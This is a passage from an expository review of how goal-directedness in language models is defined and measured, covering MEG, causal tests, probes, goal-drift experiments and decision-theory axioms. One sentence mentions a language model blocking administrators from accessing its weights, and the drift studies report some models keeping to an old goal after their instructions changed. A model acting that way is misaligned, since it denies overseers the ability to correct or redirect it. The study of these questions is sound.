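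The result also depends on how errors are treated. A formula in *Agents and Devices* averages over all error rates from 0 to 1, which would give the agent explanation 1/11 instead of 0.30 and change the odds to about 250 and 3. Half of the 1/11 comes from an agent that wants the door shut and makes a mistake every time, and it is strange to count that as a success for the intentional stance.

The agent explanation is much stronger when the system succeeds in varied situations. Suppose a system faces ten doors, each with its own code showing which button works, and presses the right button once at each door. The device needs a separate rule for each code, and the chance that all ten rules are right is (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1024. The goal of opening doors still gives a probability of 0.30, provided that the agent can read the codes, so the odds in favour of the agent explanation rise to about 300.

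An observer could also treat every possible computer program as a device, giving shorter programs more weight. Some of those programs take a goal and compute the best action, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of such a planner to the description. Orseau and colleagues mention that also penalizing programs for their running time would greatly weaken this effect.

### Measuring goal-directedness in bits

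In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) instead measure how much better a goal predicts a system's choices than chance does. They call this maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), where entropy is a measure of how random a policy is.

The calculation starts with a utility function U and a set of decisions. For each level of expected utility that some policy could reach, it takes the most random policy that reaches it. This covers competent and incompetent pursuers of the goal, and assumes nothing about them except how well they do. For a single decision, such a policy picks option d in situation s with probability proportional to

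exp(β × E[U | d, s]),

where E[U | d, s] is the expected utility of the option and β measures rationality. At β = 0 the policy is random, and as β grows it approaches the optimal one. The measure then uses whichever of these model policies best predicts the system's actual policy π:

MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|dom(D)|) ) ].

Here π′ ranges over the model policies, Pa_D is what the system observes when it makes decision D, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. The second logarithm is the score for guessing at random. The result is in bits if the logarithms are base 2.

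Take the labelled door again, with each wiring equally likely and a utility of 1 when the door opens. A system that always presses the working button is perfectly predictable from the goal. A random guess at one of two options scores −1 bit and a certain prediction scores 0, so MEG is 1 bit per choice. If the system presses the working button 90% of the time, the best model policy does the same, and MEG is

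1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.53 bits.

A script that always presses left presses the working button half the time. A model policy that presses the working button with probability p would predict "left" with probability p when the left button works and 1 − p when the right button works. The best choice is p = ½, which predicts the script's presses no better than guessing, so MEG is 0.

Often nobody knows which utility function to try. MEG for a whole class of utility functions is simply the highest value that any member achieves:

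MEG_𝒰(π) = max over U in 𝒰 of MEG_U(π).

A researcher can also name some target variables and allow every utility function over them. Rescaling a utility function doesn't change MEG, so with the door as the target, only three cases need considering: open is better, shut is better, or neither is. The three values above stay the same.

Reversing a utility function doesn't change MEG either, so a system that always presses the broken button scores 1 bit for the goal of opening the door. MacDermott and colleagues explain that MEG measures how unlikely it is that the system's performance is an accident, and that one could add a minus sign for systems that do worse than chance.

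The result depends on which situations occur, and how often. If the wiring is normal in nine rounds out of ten, the script that always presses left scores 0.53 bits, the same as a system that reads the label and errs one time in ten. If nobody ever swaps the wiring, the script scores a full bit. This is a serious weakness compared with the causal test, which the script fails in every case. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest that interventions like those in *Discovering Agents* might separate true goals from spurious ones.

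### A system with tools and an assistant without them

No source cited so far in this section computes either quantity for a language model at the two buttons, so the verdicts here come from applying the definitions.

The scaffolded system has no label, only its record of earlier presses. Each press where the record favours one button can add up to 1 bit to its MEG. If the scaffold deletes the results and each wiring is equally likely, neither button is a better choice, and MEG is 0 whatever the model does.

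Under the method of *Agents and Devices*, the scaffolded system is a borderline case, like the thermostat, if it only deals with the door. "It wants the door open and learns from its failures" predicts much the same button presses as "it changes buttons after two failures". But a scaffolded system that edits files one day and books flights the next resembles the ten doors with ten codes. An observer would need a long list of rules to predict its actions, but could infer a good deal about them from the user's request, which may be only one sentence. If the system is competent, the method should favour the agent explanation by a wide margin.

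Such a system takes its goals from instructions, so its MEG depends on whether the target includes the instruction. Suppose the user asks for the door to be open in half the rounds and shut in the other half, and the system always complies. If the target is the door alone, MEG is 0, because the system opens the door no more often than it would by choosing at random. If the target is the door and the instruction together, MEG is 1 bit. MacDermott and colleagues recommend including the instruction for such systems. The goal that explains the behaviour is then closer to "do what the user asks" than to "open the door".

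We can't tell from MEG whether a scaffolded system is pursuing the open door or the line of text reporting that the door has opened. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision can affect a target only through an intermediate variable, and that variable also screens off any other connection between them, the system is at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate variable as towards the target. The press affects the report only through the door, so the score for the door is at least as high as the score for the report. If the reports are always accurate, the two scores are equal.

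The chat assistant's decision is which button to recommend. MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG is 0 for anything a system can't affect, so if the user never acts on the advice, the assistant has no goal-directedness towards the door. But if the user follows the advice even one time in a hundred, and otherwise presses whatever they would have pressed anyway, an assistant that always names the working button scores the full bit. Good advice makes less difference when it is rarely followed, but a larger β compensates exactly. MEG therefore measures whether a system's choices fit a goal, and hardly depends on how much power the system has to achieve it.

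Cooperation is a more natural goal for an assistant than the door. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, observes that if humans produced similar outputs, we would assume they wanted to give cooperative responses, and asks whether the same goes for language models. This is difficult to check. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains that we can infer what a dog believes from its actions because we have a fair idea of what dogs want. With a language model, we are unsure of both its beliefs and its goals, and in a pure conversation there is no strong distinction between what it does and what it says.

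### Is "predict the next token" a goal?

Developers train a base model to predict the next token, so prediction is an obvious candidate for its goal. Whether the finished model has that goal depends on how one defines the target.

The goal of predicting the next word explains a good base model's output fairly well when there is an existing text to check the prediction against. Suppose someone gives the model the start of such a text and asks for the next word. The model's goal-directedness towards the next word is 0 because it cannot affect what the author wrote, but it can affect whether its guess matches. Suppose also that in half the texts the next word is "left" with probability 0.9 and otherwise "right", and that these probabilities are reversed in the other half. A model that always guesses the likelier word has a goal-directedness of 1 bit towards matching the text. A model that samples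 from accurate probabilities scores 0.53 bits, because it picks the less likely word one time in ten.

When people use the model to write, there is no existing text for its predictions to match. Training gives the model no reason to steer its output towards text that is easy to predict, because its predictions had no effect on the training text. A model that pursued high prediction scores over a long stretch of its own output would have a reason to make that output repetitive, since repetitive text is easy to predict. A base model may well produce repetitive text, but that alone wouldn't show that it was pursuing a better score.

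The comparison with AlphaGo is also less helpful than it looks. A base model's weights are a very long description, and "continue the text as a person would" is a short one. In go, however, an observer who knows the rules and the goal can work out good moves without ever looking at the weights. To work out how a person would continue a text, the observer needs a model of how people write, and that may be about as complicated as the language model. The goal only looks like the cheaper explanation if someone else supplies the model of human writing for free. (In the grid experiments, the observer did know how the environment worked.)

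The example of the woman at the door makes the problem worse, because the base model writes both her action and its result. If the story suggests that the door opens nine times in ten, the model writes "it opens" about that often. If we treat the choice between "it opens" and "it stays shut" as the decision, MEG for an open door is 0.53 bits, even though the model is only predicting that the door will open, as a weather forecaster predicts rain. Adding an equal number of stories in which the door usually jams lowers the score to 0.

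### Goals that fit any behaviour

With an unrestricted choice of goal, anything can look goal-directed. If a program always picks the model's most likely token, each prompt leads to exactly one text. Under a utility function that assigns 1 to that text and 0 to every other, the program is uniquely optimal and its MEG is the maximum possible. The same is true of a program that prints the letter "a" for ever, given a utility function that rewards only that output. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the maximum is log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits per token, or about 1,660 bits for a hundred tokens.

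Random sampling lowers the score only a little. If the utility of each text is the logarithm of the probability that the generator gives it, then at β = 1 the model policy matches the generator exactly, and MEG is the maximum minus the generator's randomness. If that randomness averages 3 bits per token, MEG is 13.6 bits per token out of a possible 16.6. The goal here is to produce text to which the model assigns high probability. This is also the only sense in which a base model is still "predicting the next token" when there is no text to compare its output with. Any text generator has a goal of this kind, and MacDermott and colleagues say that computing a language model's goal-directedness with respect to its own text would not be very insightful.

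McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) prove a general version of this in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They interpret a system by describing an environment it supposedly believes it is in and a signal of success it supposedly wants to occur at least once. Every system has some such interpretation, possibly a trivial one, and every deterministic system is the unique best performer in at least one such environment. An example is an environment where success becomes permanently impossible as soon as the system does anything other than what it in fact does. McGregor and colleagues call this result "in a sense" a no-go theorem, and a challenge for anyone who hopes, like Orseau and colleagues, to recognise agents by their behaviour.

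The theorem shows how much the Bayesian comparison depends on the choice of goals, though it doesn't refute the comparison. *Agents and Devices* allowed four balloons as goals. If it had allowed "follow exactly this path" for every path, with equal weight on each, the agent explanation would have spread its probability as thinly as the most flexible device does. MacDermott and colleagues describe two remedies, penalising complicated utility functions and choosing targets that exclude the system's own actions, and prefer the second. For a language model, that means looking at the door, the file or the user instead of the text it produces. McGregor and colleagues concede that their framework doesn't yet provide a way to tell which interpretation is better or more natural, and suspect that the answer has to do with the limited resources of real agents.

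Beliefs are as hard to pin down as goals, because inferring either from behaviour requires knowing the other. Suppose a system wants the door to open at least once, can't see the door, and considers both wirings equally likely. It gets two presses. Its best plan is to press left and then right, which succeeds 91% of the time, compared with 59% for pressing left twice. At the second press it acts as if it were 90% sure that the wires were swapped, although it has learned nothing. It does so because the second press matters only if the first one failed, and a failure would be evidence of a swap. McGregor and colleagues call this value-laden filtering. An observer who tries to infer the system's beliefs from its presses without knowing its goal will get them wrong.

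### Reading beliefs from the inside

Another approach is to look at a system's internal states. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, start with a machine whose internal state changes with each input and determines its output. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which someone has to choose actions for reward without seeing the full state of the world. To interpret the machine as solving one, a researcher assigns a belief to every internal state, in the form of probabilities for the hidden states of the world. The interpretation has to meet two conditions:

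1. Whenever an input changes the internal state, the new belief is the one that Bayes' rule gives, starting from the old belief.
2. In every state, the output is the best action given the belief.

An agent is then a machine together with an interpretation of this kind.

A very simple script can qualify. Suppose the wiring at the two buttons never changes but is unknown at the start. A failed left press or a successful right press multiplies by 9 the odds that the wires are swapped, and the opposite results divide those odds by 9. A script that keeps a running tally of these results, and presses the button that is more likely to work according to the tally, meets both conditions exactly.

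This criterion only requires that the interpretation be consistent. Prediction plays no part in it, and the beliefs don't have to be true. If someone keeps swapping the wires, the tally script will do badly because it supposedly believes that the wiring is fixed, but it still counts as an agent.

For a scaffolded system, the internal state would be the growing document that the scaffold sends to the model. The document can hold the same information as the tally. But Biehl and Virgo's definition excludes approximate updating, so the model would have to follow Bayes' rule exactly, and it would also have to choose the best button after every possible record. If the reward is the open door, a language model that occasionally pressed the worse button would fail, while the script would pass. That ranking seems backwards, and it results from requiring exactness. Biehl and Virgo present their definition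 as one example of a possible answer, and don't claim that its assumptions are realistic.

They also describe a Bayesian reasoner, which updates its beliefs but has no goal and takes no actions. This seems a better description of a base model reading the story about the door. The model may have something like a belief about which button the woman will press next, without any preference about whether she gets through.

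### Objections from 2025

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Several of their arguments use variations of the mouse-and-cheese example.

In one, there is no cheese. Every path is then equally good, so wandering at random is indistinguishable from looking for cheese, and they conclude that the definition is too permissive. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard concede in a footnote that MEG is 0 when there is no cheese. They reply that 0 is also the highest possible value in that case, so that all behaviours are equally goal-directed. But MEG is an amount of evidence, and no grade relative to the best attainable score. If both buttons are dead, a system's presses provide no evidence about whether it wants the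 door open, and 0 is the correct answer. The black hole gets the same result, provided that where the mouse ends up is all that counts. (Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that a measure that first allows for what a system is capable of might deal with such cases.)

Another objection is that it is unclear how specifically to describe the goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. It is also unclear whether it would still go for the cheese if it could only eat it tomorrow. Likewise, when a language model blocks administrators from accessing its weights, the goal could be to protect the weights, to keep running, or to finish its current task.

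An experiment in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* gives them some support. A simulated figure crosses a windy grid next to a cliff to reach a goal area, which MacDermott and colleagues enlarged from one square to four. The figure's policy was optimal for the whole area. As the area grew, MEG for the true goal fell because more policies would have done well. MEG for the best-fitting goal stayed high because the figure headed for the nearest squares, and a goal of reaching only those squares explained its path better than the true goal did. Researchers can separate two goals by creating a situation where each goal requires a different action, for example by moving the cheese. They can't do this for every possible pair of goals, so some ambiguity will always remain.

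Rajcic and Søgaard then add a second mouse. Each mouse's best move depends on the other's, so the causal graph contains a loop, and the calculation becomes intractable as the number of possible moves grows. This is a difficulty for systems that try to outguess each other. A conversation is easier to analyse because the user and the assistant take turns, and treating each turn as a separate step in the graph removes the loop. One can then measure the assistant while holding the user's way of responding fixed, though the result may not carry over to users who respond differently.

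Rajcic and Søgaard's criticism also applies to looking for goals inside the system, because different mechanisms can implement the same goal, and a goal may lie partly outside the system. A mouse, for example, may search for cheese but only be aware of looking for something yellow. Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about language models, because the networks were tiny and linear. Researchers can also look for goals in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while working on a particular input. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) does this alongside tests of behaviour.

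Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a system fits the framework used to model it. Proponents of such measures largely agree. Orseau and colleagues call their own definition relative, and McGregor and colleagues see it as a strength that a system can have several valid interpretations. But a measure can be relative to a framework without being a matter of taste, since two people who agree on the target, the available options and the situations that occur will compute the same MEG for the same policy. Rajcic and Søgaard say they are open to using such measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions prominently. In the two-button task, one of those assumptions is how often the wiring changes, and the script that always presses left can score anything from 0 to 1 bit depending on that frequency.

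## How goal-directed have tested language models been?

If a system opens the door less often than it could, there are two possible explanations. It may be unable to tell from its record which button works, or it may be able to tell and not take the trouble. The success rate alone doesn't distinguish them. MEG doesn't either, since a mistake lowers it whatever the reason for the mistake. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use the resources and capabilities it has towards a given goal, and measure it as

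(actual − random) / (best with the model's own abilities − random),

where each term is an average level of success at the task.

Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. A model's towers average 16.5 cm, and random pairs of blocks average 15.0 cm. If the model made full use of its abilities, its towers would average 17.0 cm. Its goal-directedness is then (16.5 − 15.0)/(17.0 − 15.0) = 0.75. A second model is worse at measuring blocks, and its towers could average 16.0 cm at best. If they do, it gets the full score of 1, although its towers are shorter than the first model's. A score of 0 means the model does no better than chance, and a score above 1 means the researchers have underestimated its abilities.

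The same calculation works for the two-button task. Suppose a scaffolded system is right 90% of the time when it is shown a record of presses and asked only which button works. If it used this ability at every press, it would open the door 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time, compared with 50% for random pressing. If it actually opens the door 74% of the time, its score is (0.74 − 0.50)/(0.82 − 0.50) = 0.75. A script that always presses left can't answer the question, so it has no separately measured ability to compare its presses with. The formula therefore measures how fully a system uses abilities that researchers can test on their own, not whether the system is an agent.

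### Eight models and a few blocks

In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models moved blocks by writing commands in a simulation called Blocksworld. A model could reason in writing before each command, and the program then carried out the command and returned the result. This loop is a simple scaffold, although Everitt and colleagues call the models non-scaffolded.

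There were 3, 4 or 5 blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. Each model had 30 runs, with different random seeds, for every combination of task and number of blocks. The standard deviation of a single measurement was 10% of the block's height. For an 8 cm block, that is 0.8 cm, but averaging nine measurements reduces it to less than 0.3 cm. The instructions to the model allowed unlimited measurements.

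Everitt and colleagues set four composite tasks, which each combine several abilities:

1. In Information Gathering, the model measures the blocks and builds the tallest two-block tower it can.
2. In Cognitive Effort, it knows the heights and has to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. It only has to name the towers.
3. In Plan and Execute, it also has to build them. Each action has a 20% chance of turning into a random one, and each status report has a 20% chance of including an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.
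4. The Combined task is the same as Plan and Execute, except that the model has to measure the blocks first.

To find the best a model could do, the researchers tested each ability separately. For Information Gathering, they asked the model to estimate the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a model that makes errors of this size but always acts on its estimates. The simulation adds randomly chosen recorded errors to the true heights, picks the two blocks that now look tallest, and calculates their true combined height. The average over 10,000 repetitions is the "best with the model's own abilities" in the formula.

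Most models were not fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. They seemed to fall slightly short on the two tasks that involve measuring, but the margin of error was too large to be sure. The most common failing was taking too few measurements. Every model measured a block fewer times when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and got a reading of 11.32 cm for one of them, although no block was taller than 10 cm. It wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it proceeded "for now" and built a poor pair of towers.

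The results also show that a model's goal-directedness can differ from its success at a task. No model did Plan and Execute perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as well as their abilities allowed. The GPT-4 models were almost perfect at building a given pair of towers, but when they also had to choose the towers, they did no better than the other models, which lowered their goal-directedness scores. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model as well as the task.

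Encouragement made only a modest difference. Everitt and colleagues added a line to Gemini 2.0 Flash's instructions for Information Gathering, telling it either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter. Encouragement raised its performance and discouragement lowered it, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model performed well below what its abilities allowed.

The low scores could have other explanations. Models often do worse when the context is long, so Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time within a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they had to organise the same steps themselves, so context length can't be the whole explanation. A model might also not know how to combine the steps. Judging from the logs, this seems to have been rare, although on three of the four tasks the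 models needed a hint that their first idea for the towers might not be the best.

A more serious gap is that Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models, which reason at length before they answer. They tried some, but these models often invented the environment's replies instead of waiting for them, which made systematic testing difficult. Many scaffolded systems now use reasoning models, so the scores are weak evidence about current products.

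These results bear on the explanatory criteria, one of the five families. A high score means that the assigned goal, together with the model's measured abilities, accounts well for what the model does. A low score may mean that the model has other goals as well. Everitt and colleagues mention that developers may have trained the models to keep their outputs short and finish promptly, which could be why a model measures each block only once. The results don't test the causal criterion, because the commands had the same effects throughout, apart from the random slips. Everitt and colleagues don't conclude that the models are agents, and they raise the possibility that language models are not best understood as agents.

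Several models reached full goal-directedness on Cognitive Effort, a task that can be answered in one message and is the closest in the experiment to what a chat assistant does. This result shows that the models put full effort into naming good towers, which is like naming the better button. It doesn't show that they tried to bring about anything outside the conversation.

### A grid with a useless key

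*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, by Arghal, Chen and colleagues, tests a reasoning model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, though on its lowest reasoning setting. The model moved a figure through a square grid toward a goal, one step at a time, and was shown the whole grid as text before each step. The grids were 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 squares wide, and their wall density ranged from 0 (an open grid) to 1 (a maze with no loops) in steps of 0.2. The researchers made ten grids for each combination of size and density and ran the model ten times on each grid.

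The researchers counted a move as accurate if it lay on a shortest path to the goal. Accuracy was 100% on open grids but only 67% in the densest mazes, and it also fell as the grids got larger. The lower accuracy could easily be a matter of ability, so they next changed the grids without changing their difficulty, by reflecting them, rotating them by 90 degrees, transposing them, or swapping the start with the goal. Across 300 pairs of grids, they found no statistically significant difference in any measure of performance.

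This null result is useful evidence for the explanatory criterion. A habit such as "prefer moving right" would do well on some grids and badly on their mirror images. The goal of reaching the marked square predicts most moves on all the grids, much as the goal of opening doors did in the example of ten doors with ten codes.

This experiment does not test the causal criterion, because the new layout is always visible in the prompt and the command "up" still moves the figure up. A causal test would have to reverse the commands and check whether the model compensated after observing the results.

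The researchers then blocked the way with a locked door, so the model had to fetch a key first. It succeeded in all 100 runs. Next they removed the door but left the key, which now had no use. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. However, only about 3% of all moves were non-optimal, and some moves will bring the model closer to the key by accident.

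A third version had two equally short paths to the goal, with a useless key on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key present and 75.5% without it, but with only about 100 pairs of runs, this difference could well be chance. Since the paths were equally short, the preference for the one with the key is compatible with full pursuit of the goal. The detours on the grid without a door are harder to reconcile with it. The researchers suspect that the model learned to associate keys with progress from text about games, and that this association sometimes competes with the goal in the prompt.

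"Reach the goal, with an occasional pull towards keys" describes the model's behaviour better than "reach the goal, and collect keys", which would predict the 17% of runs with a detour but get most of the other 83% wrong. The better description combines a goal explanation with a device explanation. The method of *Agents and Devices* is designed to find which kind of explanation is better overall, but for a language model the best explanation may be a mixture of the two.

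The model did much worse when squares stayed hidden until the figure came near them. It retraced its steps unnecessarily, walked into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen, although its context included all its earlier moves. In an informal trial, GPT-5.1-Thinking, then a frontier model, made the same mistakes, except that it didn't walk into walls. It reasoned mostly about its current position and seldom about what it had already tried. These observations are relevant to the causal criterion, because a scaffolded system can pass the two-button test only if it uses the record of its own actions. They don't show that such a system would fail, since remembering two failed presses is much easier than remembering a maze. The researchers attributed the failures to a lack of training on similar problems and left hidden grids for later work.

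### Looking for beliefs and plans inside the model

A move that is wrong in the true grid may be right in the grid as the model represents it. To check for this, Arghal and colleagues trained probes, small networks that predicted from the model's activations whether each square contained the figure, the goal, a wall or open space.

The probe correctly identified about 70% of squares from activations recorded just before the model began to reason. On 11 × 11 grids it reached 76%, compared with 39% for a simpler, linear probe. The decoded maps showed walls poorly and typically marked several neighbouring squares as the goal, but the probe's best guess for the goal was on average less than two steps from the true position, even on the largest grids.

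The researchers then compared the model's moves with the best moves on each decoded map. On average, 82.5% of its moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the true grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded one. This suggests that many errors came from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than weak pursuit of the goal. However, there are only four possible moves, so a wrong move will sometimes be optimal on an inaccurate map by chance. The model's moves were also optimal slightly more often on the true grid, at about 87% on average. The decoded maps predicted its moves better than the true grid when the researchers allowed for several likely positions of the figure and the goal, but this looser standard is bound to count more moves as optimal.

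After the model reasoned, the accuracy of the maps recovered by probes fell from 75% to 60%, but the model's next move became easier to predict. A probe for plans predicted the first move correctly 41.5% of the time from activations before reasoning and 66.5% of the time from those after it, compared with 25% for guessing. For sequences of five moves, the probe did better with activations from before reasoning, but even then it got all five right only 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would succeed about 0.1% of the time, but this is a weak baseline because routes through a grid are far from random. The researchers interpret these results to mean that the model starts with a rough picture of the grid and a rough route, and that reasoning narrows these down to the next step.

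A probe can show that a model contains information without showing that the model uses it. To test for use, the researchers took activations from a run in which the figure or the goal was in a different position and copied them into the original run. Copying a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts. Copying all layers at once changed the move, but only at the tokens that describe the grid or just before the model output its move. Those interventions are close to replacing the model's input grid or its output move directly.

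This evidence is relevant to accounts based on beliefs inside a system, such as Biehl and Virgo's. It gives some support to the claim that the model approximately represents where the goal is, and that its moves largely fit that representation. But it falls well short of Biehl and Virgo's condition that beliefs follow Bayes' rule exactly, and the probes never tested how the decoded beliefs change from one observation to the next.

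### Does it keep to the goal?

Reaching a square takes a few dozen steps at most. For longer stretches, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues define coherence in *Agency from a causal perspective* as the similarity of a system's goal across its different decisions. In 2023 they remarked that language agents soon veer off course, a claim about coherence that later researchers have tested directly.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put a scaffolded system in charge of a simulated investment portfolio. Its instructions gave it a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. News reports and emails from investors then pushed it towards a competing goal, such as profit, without telling it to change goals. Goal drift is the share of the budget that the system puts into stocks that suit the assigned goal when there is no pressure, minus the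 share when there is. If the shares are 80% and 60%, drift is 0.2. Like the formula of Everitt and colleagues, this measure makes some allowance for ability, because it compares the model's behaviour under pressure with the same model's behaviour in an easier setting.

When the instructions only stated the goal, drift ranged from 0.25 to 0.93, depending on the model and the goal. Adding to the instructions that this was the "one and only goal" significantly reduced drift for all four models. The best system, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but every system drifted to some degree.

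*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. When firmly instructed to maximise profit, these models showed practically no drift over 30 simulated quarters under pressure. The remark from 2023 is out of date as a general description of language agents.

The trend in task length supports the same conclusion. Menon and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Kwa and colleagues, at the evaluation organisation METR, that the length of task models complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it grows roughly 35-fold in three years. METR calls this length a time horizon and measures it by how long the task takes a skilled person.

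A model's horizon measures its success rather than its goal-directedness. The horizon can grow because the model has become better at programming, even if it uses no larger a share of its abilities than before. A model that did everything it could but programmed badly would have a short horizon. A completed task also doesn't show what the system would have done if the task had changed halfway through or its tools had begun to work differently. But completing a long task does require the system's decisions to fit together, so a long horizon is indirect evidence of coherence.

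Menon and colleagues found the limits of that coherence by giving a newer model the whole context of an older one, GPT-4o-mini, which had drifted while running the portfolio for 30 quarters. A system that is pursuing profit should treat the earlier purchases as mistakes to correct, while one that continues patterns should make more of the same purchases. In an ordinary run, these two explanations seldom predict different actions.

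Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly continued the pattern, although neither had drifted when it started from scratch. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. The reasoning versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were in between, because they usually seemed to identify the right goal but didn't fully act on it. Some of this may have been misunderstanding, since GPT-5-mini returned to the goal reliably only when the instructions stated that its budget included the stocks it already held. An inherited record had quite a different effect in a second simulation, where the system had to prioritise patients in an emergency room, so the portfolio results may not generalise.

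In another experiment, Menon and colleagues let each model pursue profit for 15 quarters, then rewrote its original instructions to make the goal minimising emissions. They sent no message about the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. The reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched, but the standard version kept pursuing profit, as did Qwen3-235B.

This experiment is relevant to retargetability, one of the dimensions of agency that MacDermott and colleagues derive from the causal approach. It also shows a problem with the idea of drift. A system that keeps pursuing profit departs from its instructions, but its goal is more consistent over the 25 quarters than that of a system that switches. Whether it counts as more or less goal-directed depends, as with MEG, on whether the target includes the instructions. Buying a stock had the same effect throughout, so the experiment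 doesn't answer the main causal question.

Arike and colleagues measured purchases to avoid relying on what models write about their own goals. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) instead examines what models wrote in 946 plans from games of Risk, a board game about conquering territory. The final objective appeared in 58.5% of Gemini's plans, 3.1% of Claude's, 1.4% of Kimi's and 0.4% of GPT-5.1's. All of Gemini's plans mentioned it once Gemini held 20 or more territories. The average gain was 5.2 territories on turns with plans that mentioned the objective and 4.1 on other turns.

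That is weak evidence about goal-directedness. Most of the plans that mention the objective must be Gemini's, and the comparison does not control for ability, so the difference in territory may reflect how well Gemini plays and how many territories it already held. A player can also pursue victory without writing the word in every plan.

### Base models and planned words

All these tests used models trained further to follow instructions. Base models are hard to include because they may not treat an instruction as something to carry out. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) compares a base model with its further-trained version, but it tests for the narrower ability to plan a later word before reaching it.

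Their method breaks a model's activations into many features, each of which tends to promote certain tokens. The model counts as planning for a later token if one of its features meets two conditions:

1. The feature promotes the later token, although the model is still working on an earlier one.
2. Suppressing the feature changes the next token and at least one of those in between, and the later token no longer appears.

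A model is improvising if a feature promotes a token but matters only immediately before the model produces it. Earlier work found that Claude 3.5 Haiku chose its rhyme word before writing the second line of a couplet. Nainani and colleagues found no sign of this in Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model from Google, though it also completed the couplet with a rhyme.

They then gave the further-trained version of Gemma-2-2B a set of short programming problems and kept 60 that it solved. They could classify 24 of these, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. The base model solved all 11 of the improvised problems but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. If its six failures had been spread at random among the 24 problems, the chance of all six being planned ones would be about 1.3%. But the planned problems may have been harder. And because the researchers had selected problems that the further-trained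 model solved, the base model could not have outscored it.

The base model sometimes failed even when it had planned ahead. One task was to find the nth tetrahedral number, which is n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. Both the base model and the version with further training had features that promoted the "2" in this formula well before it appeared. The base model also had features that promoted a minus sign, and it wrote an incorrect formula with a minus sign in it. When the researchers suppressed those features, it wrote the correct formula. They conclude that further training improves the choice between plans but does not create the ability to plan.

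This result comes from one small model and two dozen problems. It is evidence against the view that a base model always improvises one token at a time. But the model plans for a later token in its own output, so the result doesn't show whether it pursues anything outside the text. Applying the causal criterion would also require asking whether the model would plan for a different token if the program it was writing had different effects when run.

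## Are its preferences consistent enough for decision theory?

Most of the experiments so far gave a system a goal and measured how well the system pursued it. In decision theory, we start from the system's choices and check whether a single ranking of outcomes could account for all of them. If one could, we can describe the system as having a utility function, even if nobody gave it a goal. Here, saying that a system "prefers" one thing to another means only that it would choose the first over the second.

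### Four axioms

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern studied choices between lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, so pressing the left button in the two-button task is a lottery with a 0.9 chance of an open door. They placed four conditions, or axioms, on preferences:

1. Completeness: of any two lotteries, the system prefers one or is indifferent between them.
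2. Transitivity: a system that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
3. Continuity: if the system prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
4. Independence: if the system prefers A to B, mixing both with the same chance of a third outcome doesn't change that preference.

They proved that preferences meet these conditions exactly when there is a utility function U such that the system prefers lottery L to lottery M if and only if

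E[U | L] > E[U | M].

Only the zero point and the unit of U are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale.

Continuity gives a way to measure U. Suppose a system would rather have the door open today than tomorrow, and tomorrow rather than never. We can set the utility of "today" to 1 and that of "never" to 0. If the system is indifferent between "tomorrow" for certain and a 70% chance of "today" (with "never" otherwise), the utility of "tomorrow" is 0.7. We can use these utilities to predict its other choices. For example, it must prefer "tomorrow" for certain to a 60% chance of "today" (with "never" otherwise).

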